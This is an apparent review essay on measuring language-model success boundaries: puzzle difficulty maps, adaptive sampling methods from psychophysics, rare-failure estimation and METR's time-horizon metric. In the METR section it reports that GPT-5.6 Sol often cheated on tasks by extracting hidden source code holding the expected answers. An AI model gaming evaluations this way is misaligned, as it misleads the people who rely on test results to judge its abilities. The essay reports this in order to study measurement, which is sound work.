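Gao and colleagues' direct evidence comes from two puzzles, with ten runs per instance. The first is to count the numbers below a limit that are divisible by n and contain only the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7. They then required the sum of the digits to be prime, and later also required that the digits never decrease from left to right. o4-mini's success rate stayed high throughout, and GPT-4o's did not collapse when the second condition was added. The other puzzle is to find the smallest number of 5-cent stamps in a set of 1-cent and 5-cent stamps that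 can make every amount up to a limit. Adding a third kind of stamp hurt both models' performance, GPT-4o's more than o4-mini's.

An extra condition can make a problem easier, though. If n is 3, the digits of every valid number add up to a multiple of 3. The only prime multiple of 3 is 3, and the only number with permitted digits that add up to 3 is 3 itself, so the first extra condition reduces the answer to 1. The experiment also used a different puzzle for each kind of change, so the difference could come from the puzzles. A fairer test would make both kinds of change to the same puzzle and match them by the amount of work they add.

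Gao and colleagues also generated variants of school mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. GPT-5's accuracy on MATH fell from 99.7% on the originals to 72.6% on the variants, but the scores don't separate the two kinds of change. The asymmetry is a promising hypothesis that needs testing on more than two puzzles.

Gao and colleagues used the same data to map accuracy for every pair of four measures of difficulty. Accuracy fell most when reasoning depth and the complexity of the expressions were both high, an interaction they call "multiplicative rather than additive". A multiplicative effect can be worse or milder than an additive one, depending on the scale. For example, if each factor alone lowers the success rate from 90% to 60%, adding the two losses predicts 30% when both are present, while multiplying the two ratios predicts 40%, a milder drop. Gao and colleagues don't fit either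 rule to the data, and their map has no data in many of the cells where both factors are high.

In the maps for QwQ, and to a lesser extent o4-mini, neighbouring cells often alternate between high and low accuracy. Gao and colleagues interpret this as brittle reasoning. Cells with only a few problems would produce the same pattern by chance, and the paper doesn't report how many each cell holds. A real pattern should reappear in the same cells if the test is repeated with fresh problems.

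### A working system for parametric maps

*From Benchmarks to Cognitive Landscapes* (2025) describes ReasonScape, an open-source system that its developer built at home to measure success surfaces. Four consumer graphics cards ran more than two million tests of 41 models on 12 kinds of task in about two months.

Each task has a generator that takes a set of coordinates. For a sorting task, these are the length of the list and the number of changes between capital and small letters. For an object-tracking task, they are the number of objects, changes and distracting instructions. The coordinates also set the random seed, so the same coordinates always produce the same sequence of problems. The first 1,000 problems in a sample of 5,000 are therefore the same as those in a sample of 1,000, and the developer can extend old results without repeating them. Different models also get the same problems,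 which paired comparisons require.

The user chooses how many cells to test (the sampling density) and how narrow each cell's confidence interval should be (the precision level). Sampling continues until it reaches the target precision or a safety limit. A user can test only the corners of the map first, then add cells where the results are interesting. Two million tests amount to about 4,000 per model and task, so a grid of 100 cells would get about 40 per cell.

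ReasonScape also corrects for guessing, which the proofs with two and four branches would need. If guessing succeeds at a rate g, the usual correction is

corrected rate = (measured rate − g)/(1 − g).

With two branches to choose from, the guessing rate g is 50%, so the correction turns a measured rate of 50% into 0% and one of 75% into 50%. It assumes that a model without the answer picks evenly among the options, so it fails for models with a fixed preference, such as those that called almost every 3-SAT formula satisfiable. The developer also found that the same ability can look 30 percentage points higher or lower depending on whether the model picks from a list of answers or writes its own.

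The maps mark runs that hit the 8,000-token reasoning limit separately from other failures, so readers can see where a boundary might come from the token budget.

### Whether a critical length belongs to the model

In *Limited Reasoning Space*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) claim that each model has a critical reasoning length beyond which accuracy collapses. They measured accuracy on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, while varying the number of reasoning steps from 4 to 64 and the difficulty across ten levels. Accuracy dropped at about 12 steps for Mistral-7B and 22 for Mixtral-8x7B. They conclude that the critical length is "an intrinsic property determined by model capacity".

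The number of reasoning steps is a feature of the model's answer, not a problem parameter, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they varied it. If they sorted finished answers by length, failure may have caused the length rather than the reverse, because a model that has already gone wrong may keep trying and produce a longer answer.

Their own theory also makes the critical length depend on test conditions. It assumes that each step multiplies the existing error by e^λ and adds random noise with variance σ², and that reasoning fails when the variance of the total error reaches a threshold Ψ. Starting from zero error, this happens after

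N* = (1/2λ) × ln(1 + Ψ(e^(2λ) − 1)/σ²)

steps. The noise comes from sampling, so it should change with temperature, which Li and colleagues kept at 0.7. If λ is 0.1 and the critical length is 22, halving σ² raises it to about 25. As σ² approaches zero, the critical length grows without limit. Taken literally, the formula predicts that a model without sampling noise never fails, yet R1 still failed on 8 disks at temperature zero.

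Li and colleagues propose Halo, a method for extending the critical length. When a measure of the model's uncertainty gets too high, Halo has the model summarise its progress and start again from the summary. If this works, the critical length depends on the procedure as well as the model. The reported gains are hard to judge because the paper gives two different success rates, 56.8% and 49.7%, for Halo with the same Llama model, benchmark and settings.

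If the critical length were intrinsic, it would stay the same when the temperature, prompt, token budget, step size and kind of problem change. Other experiments suggest that it does not. The reasoning models that Rameshkumar and colleagues tested failed at very different lookaheads when the same graphs were written as links and as sentences, and sorting the links of a chain was enough to make the models nearly perfect. In the Tower of Hanoi, gpt-4.1-mini completed more than a million moves when each request asked for only one move and voting corrected its mistakes.

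Mixtral-8x7B stayed accurate over longer answers than Mistral-7B did on the same problems and under the same conditions. It would take many more than two models to establish whether a model's capacity determines the length over which it stays accurate.

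## Methods for choosing where to sample

Suppose an experimenter maps two problem parameters with ten values each and wants the success rate in every cell to within 10 percentage points. This takes 97 runs per cell, or 9,700 in total. A third parameter with ten values raises the total to 97,000, and a fourth to 970,000. If the drop in success is steep, the capability boundary passes through only 10 to 20 of the 100 cells in the two-parameter map. At least 80% of the runs then go to cells where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, and these runs reveal little about where the boundary is.

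An experimenter who mainly wants to locate the boundary can fit a curve to the results, so that runs in one cell also improve the estimates for neighbouring cells. They can also use early results to decide where to run next. Both methods reduce the number of runs needed by assuming something about the shape of the success surface, and both can mislead if that assumption is wrong.

### Fitting a curve to a drop

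For a single parameter x, a common choice is the logistic curve:

success rate = 1/(1 + e^(β(x − m))).

The midpoint m is the value of x at which the success rate is 50%, and β sets the steepness. At the midpoint, the success rate falls by β/4 per unit of x. The transition width is 4.4/β.

Close to the midpoint, the curve is almost a straight line with slope s = β/4, so the success rate is about 0.5 − s(x − m). Suppose the experimenter makes n runs at one value of x near the midpoint, and the model gets a share p̂ of them right. Solving for m gives the estimate x + (p̂ − 0.5)/s. An error in p̂ therefore produces an error in m that is 1/s times as large:

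standard error of m ≈ (standard error of p̂)/s.

If the success rate falls by 50 percentage points per disk, 100 runs near the midpoint estimate the rate with a standard error of 5 points, and so locate the midpoint with a standard error of 0.1 disk. In the Tower of Hanoi results of Igbinedion and colleagues, the success rate fell about half as steeply, so 100 runs would locate those midpoints with a standard error of about 0.2 disk.

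Tracing the boundary on the ten-by-ten map would take 1,000 well-placed runs, 100 in each row, instead of 9,700. Finding the steep part of each row would take some exploratory runs as well. Each new parameter still multiplies the number of rows by ten. Fitting a single formula to the whole surface would take fewer runs, but errors in the formula would affect every row.

Runs at one setting can't show how steep the curve is, because steep and shallow curves can pass through the same point. Estimating the slope takes runs at settings on both sides of the midpoint. If the two settings are too close together, noise hides the difference in their success rates. If they are too far apart, almost every run succeeds at one and fails at the other, whatever the exact slope.

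To find the best distance d, let u = βd and let p be the success rate at one of the two settings. Each run gives information about the midpoint in proportion to p(1 − p) and about the slope in proportion to p(1 − p)u². The joint uncertainty is smallest when the product of these two quantities is largest, which happens at u = 1.54, where the success rates are about 82% and 18%.

With β = 2, these settings lie 0.8 disk on either side of the midpoint. Splitting 100 runs between them gives a standard error of 0.13 disk for the midpoint, slightly worse than 0.10, but also estimates the slope and the transition width to within about 17%. An experimenter would have to round the settings to whole numbers of disks. Choosing them also requires a rough estimate of the midpoint and slope, which is why the methods below work in stages.

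### Guesses and lapses

A logistic curve runs from 100% to 0%, but real success rates may not. A model can guess the right answer to a problem it can't solve, and it can fail an easy problem for an unrelated reason, such as a badly formatted answer. Researchers who study perception allow for both with

success rate = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x),

where γ is the guess rate, λ is the lapse rate and F is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1.

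Leaving out the guess rate shifts the estimated boundary. With four answer options and γ = 25%, the success rate is 62.5% at the true midpoint of F and falls to 50% where F is one third. A plain logistic curve with β = 2 would put the midpoint 0.35 disks too high, more than three times the standard error from 100 runs.

Leaving out the lapse rate mostly distorts the slope. With β = 2 and a lapse rate of 5%, the success rate still crosses 50% within about 0.05 disk of the true midpoint. But three disks below the midpoint, the model succeeds about 95% of the time, while the plain curve predicts 99.8%. A plain curve that passed through 50% at the midpoint and 95% three disks below it would have about half the true slope, and so about twice the true transition width.

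Practice in perception research is consistent with this calculation. *ASTEROID*, a paper on a depth vision test, fixes the lapse rate at 3% because its exact value rarely affects the threshold. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* lets the lapse rate vary between 0 and 10% when fitting the whole curve, to reduce the bias from isolated lapses.

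### Staircases and Bayesian procedures

Perception researchers have long looked for ways to find thresholds, such as the faintest tone a person can hear, in few trials. *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, a description of software for hearing tests, attributes the simple up-down staircase to von Békésy. On the Tower of Hanoi, this method would add a disk after every success and remove one after every failure. Steps up and down balance at the number of disks where the success rate is 50%. That number is usually estimated by averaging the sizes at which the staircase changes direction, called reversals.

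A staircase can also target a higher success rate. If it adds a disk only after two successes in a row, the steps balance where the chance of two straight successes is 50%, which means a success rate of 70.7%. Requiring three successes raises the rate to 79.4% but takes more trials. In simulations reported in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, 20 reversals took an average of 67 trials with the two-success rule and 146 with the three-success rule. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* describes an alternative that uses unequal steps. A rise of one step after a success and a drop of three after a failure balance at 75%, because 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3.

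A Bayesian procedure uses all the earlier results to choose each new setting. It starts with a probability for every candidate midpoint, multiplies each by the chance of the observed result if that midpoint were true, and rescales the products to add up to 100%. The next run goes near the current best estimate. Here is an example with five equally likely candidates and β = 2:

| Candidate midpoint (disks) | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
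|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any runs | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After a success on 8 disks | 1% | 5% | 20% | 35% | 39% |
| After a further failure on 9 disks | 2% | 10% | 39% | 39% | 10% |

Two runs are enough to concentrate 78% of the probability on two candidates, but only because the procedure assumes the slope.

In both cases it is better to use the adaptive rule only to choose where to sample, and then fit a full curve to the results. *Psychophysics with children* simulated participants whose attention sometimes lapsed. Fitting a curve gave less biased thresholds than averaging the reversals or taking the most probable value from QUEST, a Bayesian procedure. This held even when the fit assumed no lapses.

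The evidence for these procedures comes from human participants and simulations of them. With a language model, however, an experimenter can run hundreds of attempts at once, so a staircase should move after each batch of runs rather than after each run.

### Finding a boundary across several parameters

Level-set estimation looks for the whole boundary at once. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, adapted it to yes-or-no outcomes. Their method gives each point x on the map a hidden score f(x) and a success rate Φ(f(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The scores follow a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby points tend to have similar values. After some runs, the Gaussian process gives every point an estimated score μ with standard deviation σ. For a 50% boundary, a point lies on the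 failing side with probability Φ(−μ/σ).

An acquisition rule then chooses the next run. The older "straddle" rule picks the point with the highest value of 1.96σ − |μ|, which favours points that are close to the boundary or poorly known. Suppose one point has μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, and another has μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8. Their values are 0.10 and 1.07, so the rule picks the second point, which is probably farther from the boundary but much less well known.

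The straddle rule tends to pick too many points at the edges of the map, where uncertainty is high because data lie on only one side. Letham and colleagues therefore derived formulas for how a success or failure at one point would change the probabilities everywhere else. One of their rules picks the run that should most reduce the total uncertainty about which side of the boundary each point is on. Another picks the run that should most change the estimated size of the failing region.

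With two parameters, every rule tested beat a quasi-random design, which spreads points evenly, and the straddle rule was among the best. With six and eight parameters, the two rules that use the whole map did best, while the straddle rule did no better than evenly spread points. A single run near a boundary gives little information, so the simpler rules kept sampling at the edges, never reducing the uncertainty there enough to move elsewhere. For a success map with two parameters, the straddle rule is probably good enough, but an experimenter should compare it with evenly spread points.

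These rules choose the next run but don't determine when to stop. They would keep choosing a cell with a success rate of exactly 50% forever. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a margin around the threshold, such as 45% to 55%. The method calculates the probability that each point is above the threshold, below it or inside the margin, and gives the point the most probable label. The chance that the label is wrong is one minus its probability.

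The next run tests the point most likely to be mislabeled. The chance of any error on the map is at most the sum of the points' chances of being mislabeled, so the experimenter can stop with 95% confidence once that sum falls to 5%. On a map of 100 cells, the average chance of error per cell must be 0.05% or less. The guarantee depends on the Gaussian process describing the surface correctly. Ishibashi and colleagues also assume normally distributed measurement noise, which single right-or-wrong runs don't have. The same bound would apply to the probabilities from Letham and colleagues' model.

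A Gaussian process also tends to smooth over a sudden jump. In *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) instead fit a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two kinds of labelled points, without estimating the height of the surface. Their method then generates candidate points along the current boundary and tests a well-spaced selection of them, which improves the boundary where few points are nearby.

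The method assumes that repeating a run gives the same result. This holds when the model's output is fully repeatable and each cell contains one instance. Under ordinary sampling, a single run near the boundary has a roughly even chance of success, so the classifier would fit random successes and failures.

Researchers have tested these boundary-finding methods on synthetic functions, human vision, silicon ingots and engineering simulations. Most of the adaptive methods tested on language models are used to answer somewhat different questions.

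### Adaptive tests of language models

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to a boundary search. In one part of the study, models had to follow writing instructions with added constraints, such as a length limit. The search targets instructions that a model follows about half the time. It shifts towards more constraints if the model passes easily and towards fewer if it fails, much like a staircase procedure. It also returns more often to requests and constraints that have produced pass rates near 50%.

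Wang and colleagues used the Rasch model to place language models and instructions on one scale, where the log-odds of passing equal the model's ability minus the instruction's difficulty. They set the scale by running nine open models 40 times on each instruction. The search found harder instructions for stronger models, and the average predicted pass rate on them was between 35% and 56%. But for individual instructions, predicted and observed pass rates typically differed by 16 to 29 percentage points, while chance would explain a difference of only about 8 points with 40 runs. A single scale evidently misses much of what makes an instruction hard for a particular model.

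This also affects the stated precision. Falcon-H1R-7B was stronger than all nine reference models, so the search generated new instructions for it. Adding 49 of them raised its estimated ability by 0.38, enough to raise a 50% pass rate to 59%. This increase in estimated ability is more than ten times the standard error, which doesn't account for errors in the scale itself.

In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) used o4-mini to divide mathematics into 78 skills and write about 109 tasks for each. They placed the skills on a two-dimensional map by the similarity of their descriptions and fitted a Gaussian process to a model's scores. They compared two rules for choosing which skill to test next. For o3-mini, choosing the skill expected to most reduce average uncertainty across the map lowered uncertainty faster than choosing the skill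 with the most uncertain predicted score, but both rules reduced prediction error at a similar rate. The study doesn't report by what overall factor the method reduces the testing needed. The map's axes have no units, so a boundary on it would not correspond to a problem size.

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) achieves the largest reduction in the number of questions needed to estimate an ordinary benchmark score. It learns from other models' results which questions models tend to get right or wrong together, then picks the questions that should most reduce the uncertainty in a new model's average. On four benchmarks, competing methods needed 8 to 65 times as many questions as ProEval to come within one percentage point of Gemini 2.5 Flash's true average.

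The system often needed only one or two questions, so almost all the information came from the other models, which is risky if the new model behaves differently. Using dissimilar models could increase the error up to a hundredfold, so the system uses only models with similar results and gives no estimate if it finds fewer than three. An average also doesn't locate a boundary, but a similar method could use older models' success maps as a starting point for mapping a new one.

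*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* fits a boundary, which it defines as the highest accuracy that models typically reach with a given amount of training compute. It selects which models to test, not which problems. It favours models that most reduce the average uncertainty of the fitted S-shaped curve relative to the computation needed to test them, and it spreads them across the range of training compute. Testing about 20% of the models, weighted by size, gave nearly the same curves as testing all of them, and 5% was enough on two of the six benchmarks. The same principle could be used to choose which values of a problem parameter to test, but it may not reduce testing by as much, because the reduction was measured across models.

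### Searching for very rare failures

Where a model almost always succeeds, it may be useful to know whether it fails once in a thousand runs or once in a hundred thousand. Measuring a failure rate of 0.001% with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million ordinary runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reduced the number of runs needed by sampling more often where failures are likely.

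One study used templates from school mathematics with about 100,000 versions each, and counted a version as a failure when the majority of several answers was wrong. Failures clustered on particular values. In one template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures were on versions containing the fraction 2/7.

The method first tests random versions and records which values occur in the failures. It then draws those values more often and repeats the process. Counting all the failures equally would overstate the failure rate, so the final estimate weights each failure by its original probability of being drawn divided by its new one. A failure that became 50 times as likely to be drawn counts for one fiftieth. The method also keeps drawing some versions at random in case failures occur at other values.

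The number of runs saved by targeted sampling depends on how completely failures cluster. Suppose a parameter has 100 equally likely values, and the model fails 10% of the time on one of them and never on the others. Testing only that value would estimate the overall failure rate as precisely as sampling values at random, with about 110 times fewer runs. If the other 99 values account for even a fifth of the failures, spread evenly, targeted sampling can reduce the number of runs by a factor of at most about 3.5.

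Kim and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The saving reached 156-fold for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on another template, it rose from 3.7-fold with four votes per question to 16-fold with 16 votes, because voting removes scattered errors and leaves the systematic ones. The researchers excluded combinations of model and template with too few failures to study, so the savings don't apply where failures are hardest to find.

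### Predicting difficulty without runs

A good prediction of difficulty would show where to start sampling, or even replace some runs. Hong and colleagues have a language model translate a problem into a list of variables, constraints and the question asked. A program turns the list into a graph, and a statistical model predicts the success rate from the graph's structure. They tested the method on four language models and seven benchmarks.

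AUROC rose from 69% for the best earlier method to 73%. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted success rate than a randomly chosen wrong one. The main measure of error fell from 0.465 to 0.421. Always predicting the benchmark's average success rate scored about 0.48, so most of the uncertainty remained.

Training the predictor also took ten runs on each of about 160 problems for each model and benchmark. Those 1,600 or so runs would be enough to sample 16 cells of a map 100 times each. The method may be more useful for comparing problems within a cell. It could show why a model solves one golfer puzzle and fails another of the same size, which could suggest a problem parameter missing from the map.

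In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tried to predict how difficult 5,230 tasks were for AI agents. Their predictor used the task descriptions and a measure of how uncertain other language models were when reading a written analysis of each task. The rank correlation between predicted and measured difficulty was 0.40 when the predictor was trained on tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.23 on benchmarks it had not seen. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that the method uses 25 times fewer tokens than attempting every task ten times.

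They also found that AUROC can make a useless predictor look good. A predictor that gave every task the same difficulty scored 0.715, because stronger agents succeed more often than weaker ones. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the measure separately for each model and benchmark. Correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 can help an experimenter choose where to begin, but they are too weak to locate a boundary.

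### Where adaptive methods fail

A staircase assumes that larger problems are harder, but GPT-5.2 with voting always solved the checkers puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour and nearly always with 16, but never with 15 or 17. A staircase that starts at 14 would alternate between 14 and 15 forever. One that starts at 16 would alternate between 16 and 17 until a rare failure on 16 moved it to smaller sizes. Either would give a clear boundary without showing that success rates rise again. Accuracy that dips near the 3-SAT threshold and then recovers has two boundaries, and a staircase would find at most one. A Gaussian process can represent such shapes, but only if some runs use settings far from the currently estimated boundary.

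A fitted curve with the wrong shape causes the largest errors away from the data. The constant-error model predicts a lopsided curve for the Tower of Hanoi, with a long tail toward small puzzles. A logistic curve that matches it at the midpoint gives almost the right transition width, but puts the 99% success level 4.8 disks below the midpoint instead of 6.1. Someone who needs 99% reliability should therefore sample near the 99% level.

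Adaptive methods also sample the same few cells repeatedly. If they reuse the same instances, they find the boundary for those instances only. At a slope of 50 points per disk, the earlier example of ten instances with ten runs each would leave the midpoint uncertain by 0.25 disk, compared with 0.1 disk if every run used a new instance.

Using the results to decide when to stop sampling biases the estimated success rate. If an experimenter runs an instance until the first success and reports successes divided by runs, a true rate of 50% gives an average estimate of 69%. Stopping at the tenth success overstates small rates by about 11% on average, and dividing 9 by one less than the number of runs removes this bias. Schaeffer and colleagues used a version of this rule, but only after a large fixed number of runs, which makes the bias smaller.

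Confidence intervals also become less reliable when the experimenter uses the results to decide when to stop sampling. Suppose the true success rate is 50%, and an experimenter checks the 95% interval after 25, 50, 75 and 100 runs, stopping as soon as it excludes 50%. The interval will wrongly exclude 50% well over 10% of the time, although each check alone has an error rate of about 5%.

Choosing where to run next is less harmful than choosing when to stop. Kazdan and colleagues give extra runs to the hardest problems. They argue that their fitted curve still converges as runs accumulate, because each choice depends only on past results and every problem keeps getting runs. Long-run convergence doesn't make ordinary intervals valid for a small adaptive sample.

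The simplest way to check an estimated boundary is to test it with a fixed number of new runs. *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation* ran this check on people after four procedures had each estimated the image contrast at which a person would be right 70% of the time. Participants were right 84% of the time at the contrasts chosen by a classic staircase, and two of the other procedures did no better. Only a modified staircase came close, at 71%. About 100 new runs would usually reveal a 14-point error like this in a language model's estimated boundary.

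## Success against task length in practical work

To map success on practical work, researchers collect tasks and then look for a scale on which to arrange them. The best-known scale is the time a skilled person would need. Researchers can't choose points on a grid of parameters, because they have no way to generate, for example, a software bug that takes exactly four hours to fix.

### METR's time horizon

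METR, a research non-profit, pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can. The *human time* of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. AI agents (language models that use tools over many steps) attempt the same tasks, and a program scores each run as a pass or a failure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task.

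For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time. With human time t, the curve is

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Both horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

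METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope at about 0.6 per doubling of human time, which corresponds to a β of 0.87. At that slope, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

### Too few long tasks

These are METR's 50% horizons for five models, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
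| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

The first three rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and predate a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

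The intervals are wide because the suite has few tasks that the newest models fail. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Scoring decisions can matter even more than the number of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) got the 11.3-hour estimate by counting the cheating runs as failures. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

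Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

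### Tasks that need judgment

METR's software tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while much real work depends on context that the agent lacks. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. They also do worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. This may be because reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Faisal reports a similar gap in OpenAI's data between work with checkable answers and work that needs judgment.

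### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant-error model with minutes in place of steps, in which an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. The model would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't reliably do two days' work, because it must avoid a fatal mistake on both days.

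If the proposal is right, every model's 50% horizon should be ln 0.5/ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times as long as its 80% horizon. Published figures can test this. Ord gives both horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's original figures for o3 and GPT-5. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from a March analysis by METR (2026), with the 80% value inferred from its table of corrections.

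| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 |

Ord regarded the first ratio as close enough to 3.1, given the noise. The later ratios are harder to reconcile with the prediction, although the fitting method inflates the last one. METR's curve has no lapse rate, a term that accounts for occasional failures on easy tasks, so a few such failures make the curve shallower. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours, a ratio of roughly 4. Opus 4.6's ratio is about 5 when all models are given the same slope, which predicted held-out tasks better than separate slopes did.

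In February 2026 Ord abandoned the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts another researcher's reanalysis of METR's data with the Weibull curve,

success rate = exp(−(λt)^k),

where λ sets the time scale and k determines how the failure rate changes with length. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the curve has a half-life. If k is below 1, the rate falls as tasks get longer. The estimate of k was significantly below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6, which corresponds to a ratio of 3.1^(1/0.6), or about 6.6.

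The choice of curve matters most to people who need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, but a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies 37 seconds. The Weibull and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks.

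However, the title of Ord's second essay overstates what the data show. METR's scores record whether a run passed, not when it went wrong. They show how success varies with task length, but not whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a single task. Agents might recover from mistakes, or rarely fail once they have understood what to do, but the same curve can appear even if the failure rate stays constant throughout each task.

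### How mixing tasks flattens a curve

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the first paper. Suppose a suite contains equal numbers of three kinds of task at every length. The agent has a constant failure rate on each kind, with a half-life of 12 minutes on the hard ones, one hour on the medium ones and five hours on the easy ones. These are its success rates:

| Human time | 3 min | 12 min | 1 hour | 5 hours | 25 hours |
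|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 84% | 50% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium tasks | 97% | 87% | 50% | 3% | 0% |
| Easy tasks | 99% | 97% | 87% | 50% | 3% |
| All tasks | 93% | 78% | 47% | 18% | 1% |

For each kind of task alone, success falls from 90% to 10% over a 21.9-fold increase in length. For all tasks together, the same drop takes a 112-fold increase, from 4.7 minutes to 8.7 hours. Their 50% horizon is 4.8 times their 80% horizon, which is within the range of METR's published ratios. Their failure rate per minute seems to decline with length only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind.

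The same effect helps to explain why METR's curves are flatter than those for puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi results of Igbinedion and colleagues, success fell from 90% to 10% over 3.8 to 4.9 doublings of the number of moves. At METR's average slope, the same fall takes 7.3 doublings of the time a human needs for the task. The Hanoi curve is steeper partly because it doesn't average over easy and hard problems of the same length.

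Repeated runs show that a model's success rate can differ greatly between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all passed or all failed. That share would have been about 60% if runs were independent and success depended only on task length, as in the fitted curve.

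This is good evidence that mixing tasks of different difficulty flattens the curves, but not that the failure rate within each task is constant, since agents could also recover from errors. Separating the two effects would require running agents on versions of the same task at several lengths, or recording when each run first went wrong.

Errors in the human times also group tasks of different lengths together, because a task recorded as two hours long may really take 40 minutes or six hours. METR estimated in March that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon to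 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 6.0. With the same correction, the ratio was 5.5 for the Weibull curve and 5.2 for the shared-slope curve. Noise may therefore account for much of the original tenfold ratio, but the corrected ratios remain well above 3.1. METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

A gentle curve over a whole suite can therefore hide a sharp drop on each kind of task. In the invented example, an agent succeeds on 47% of one-hour tasks overall, but on only 3% of the hard ones.

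### Problems with task length as a scale

Nobody can turn a 30-minute debugging task into a five-hour one and keep everything else the same, so human time isn't a problem parameter in the sense used for puzzles. Longer tasks may have more steps, need harder ideas or come from another field. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task between two and four hours, but most of those few tasks came from cybersecurity contests, so the failures may reflect the model's skill in cybersecurity more than how long it can keep working.

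Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for models, and found it almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of 3 minutes and 25 minutes were about equally hard for models, so a model needs to improve much less to raise its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curves predicted held-out tasks better than METR's did, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They caution that the relationship could bend again at lengths METR has not tested.

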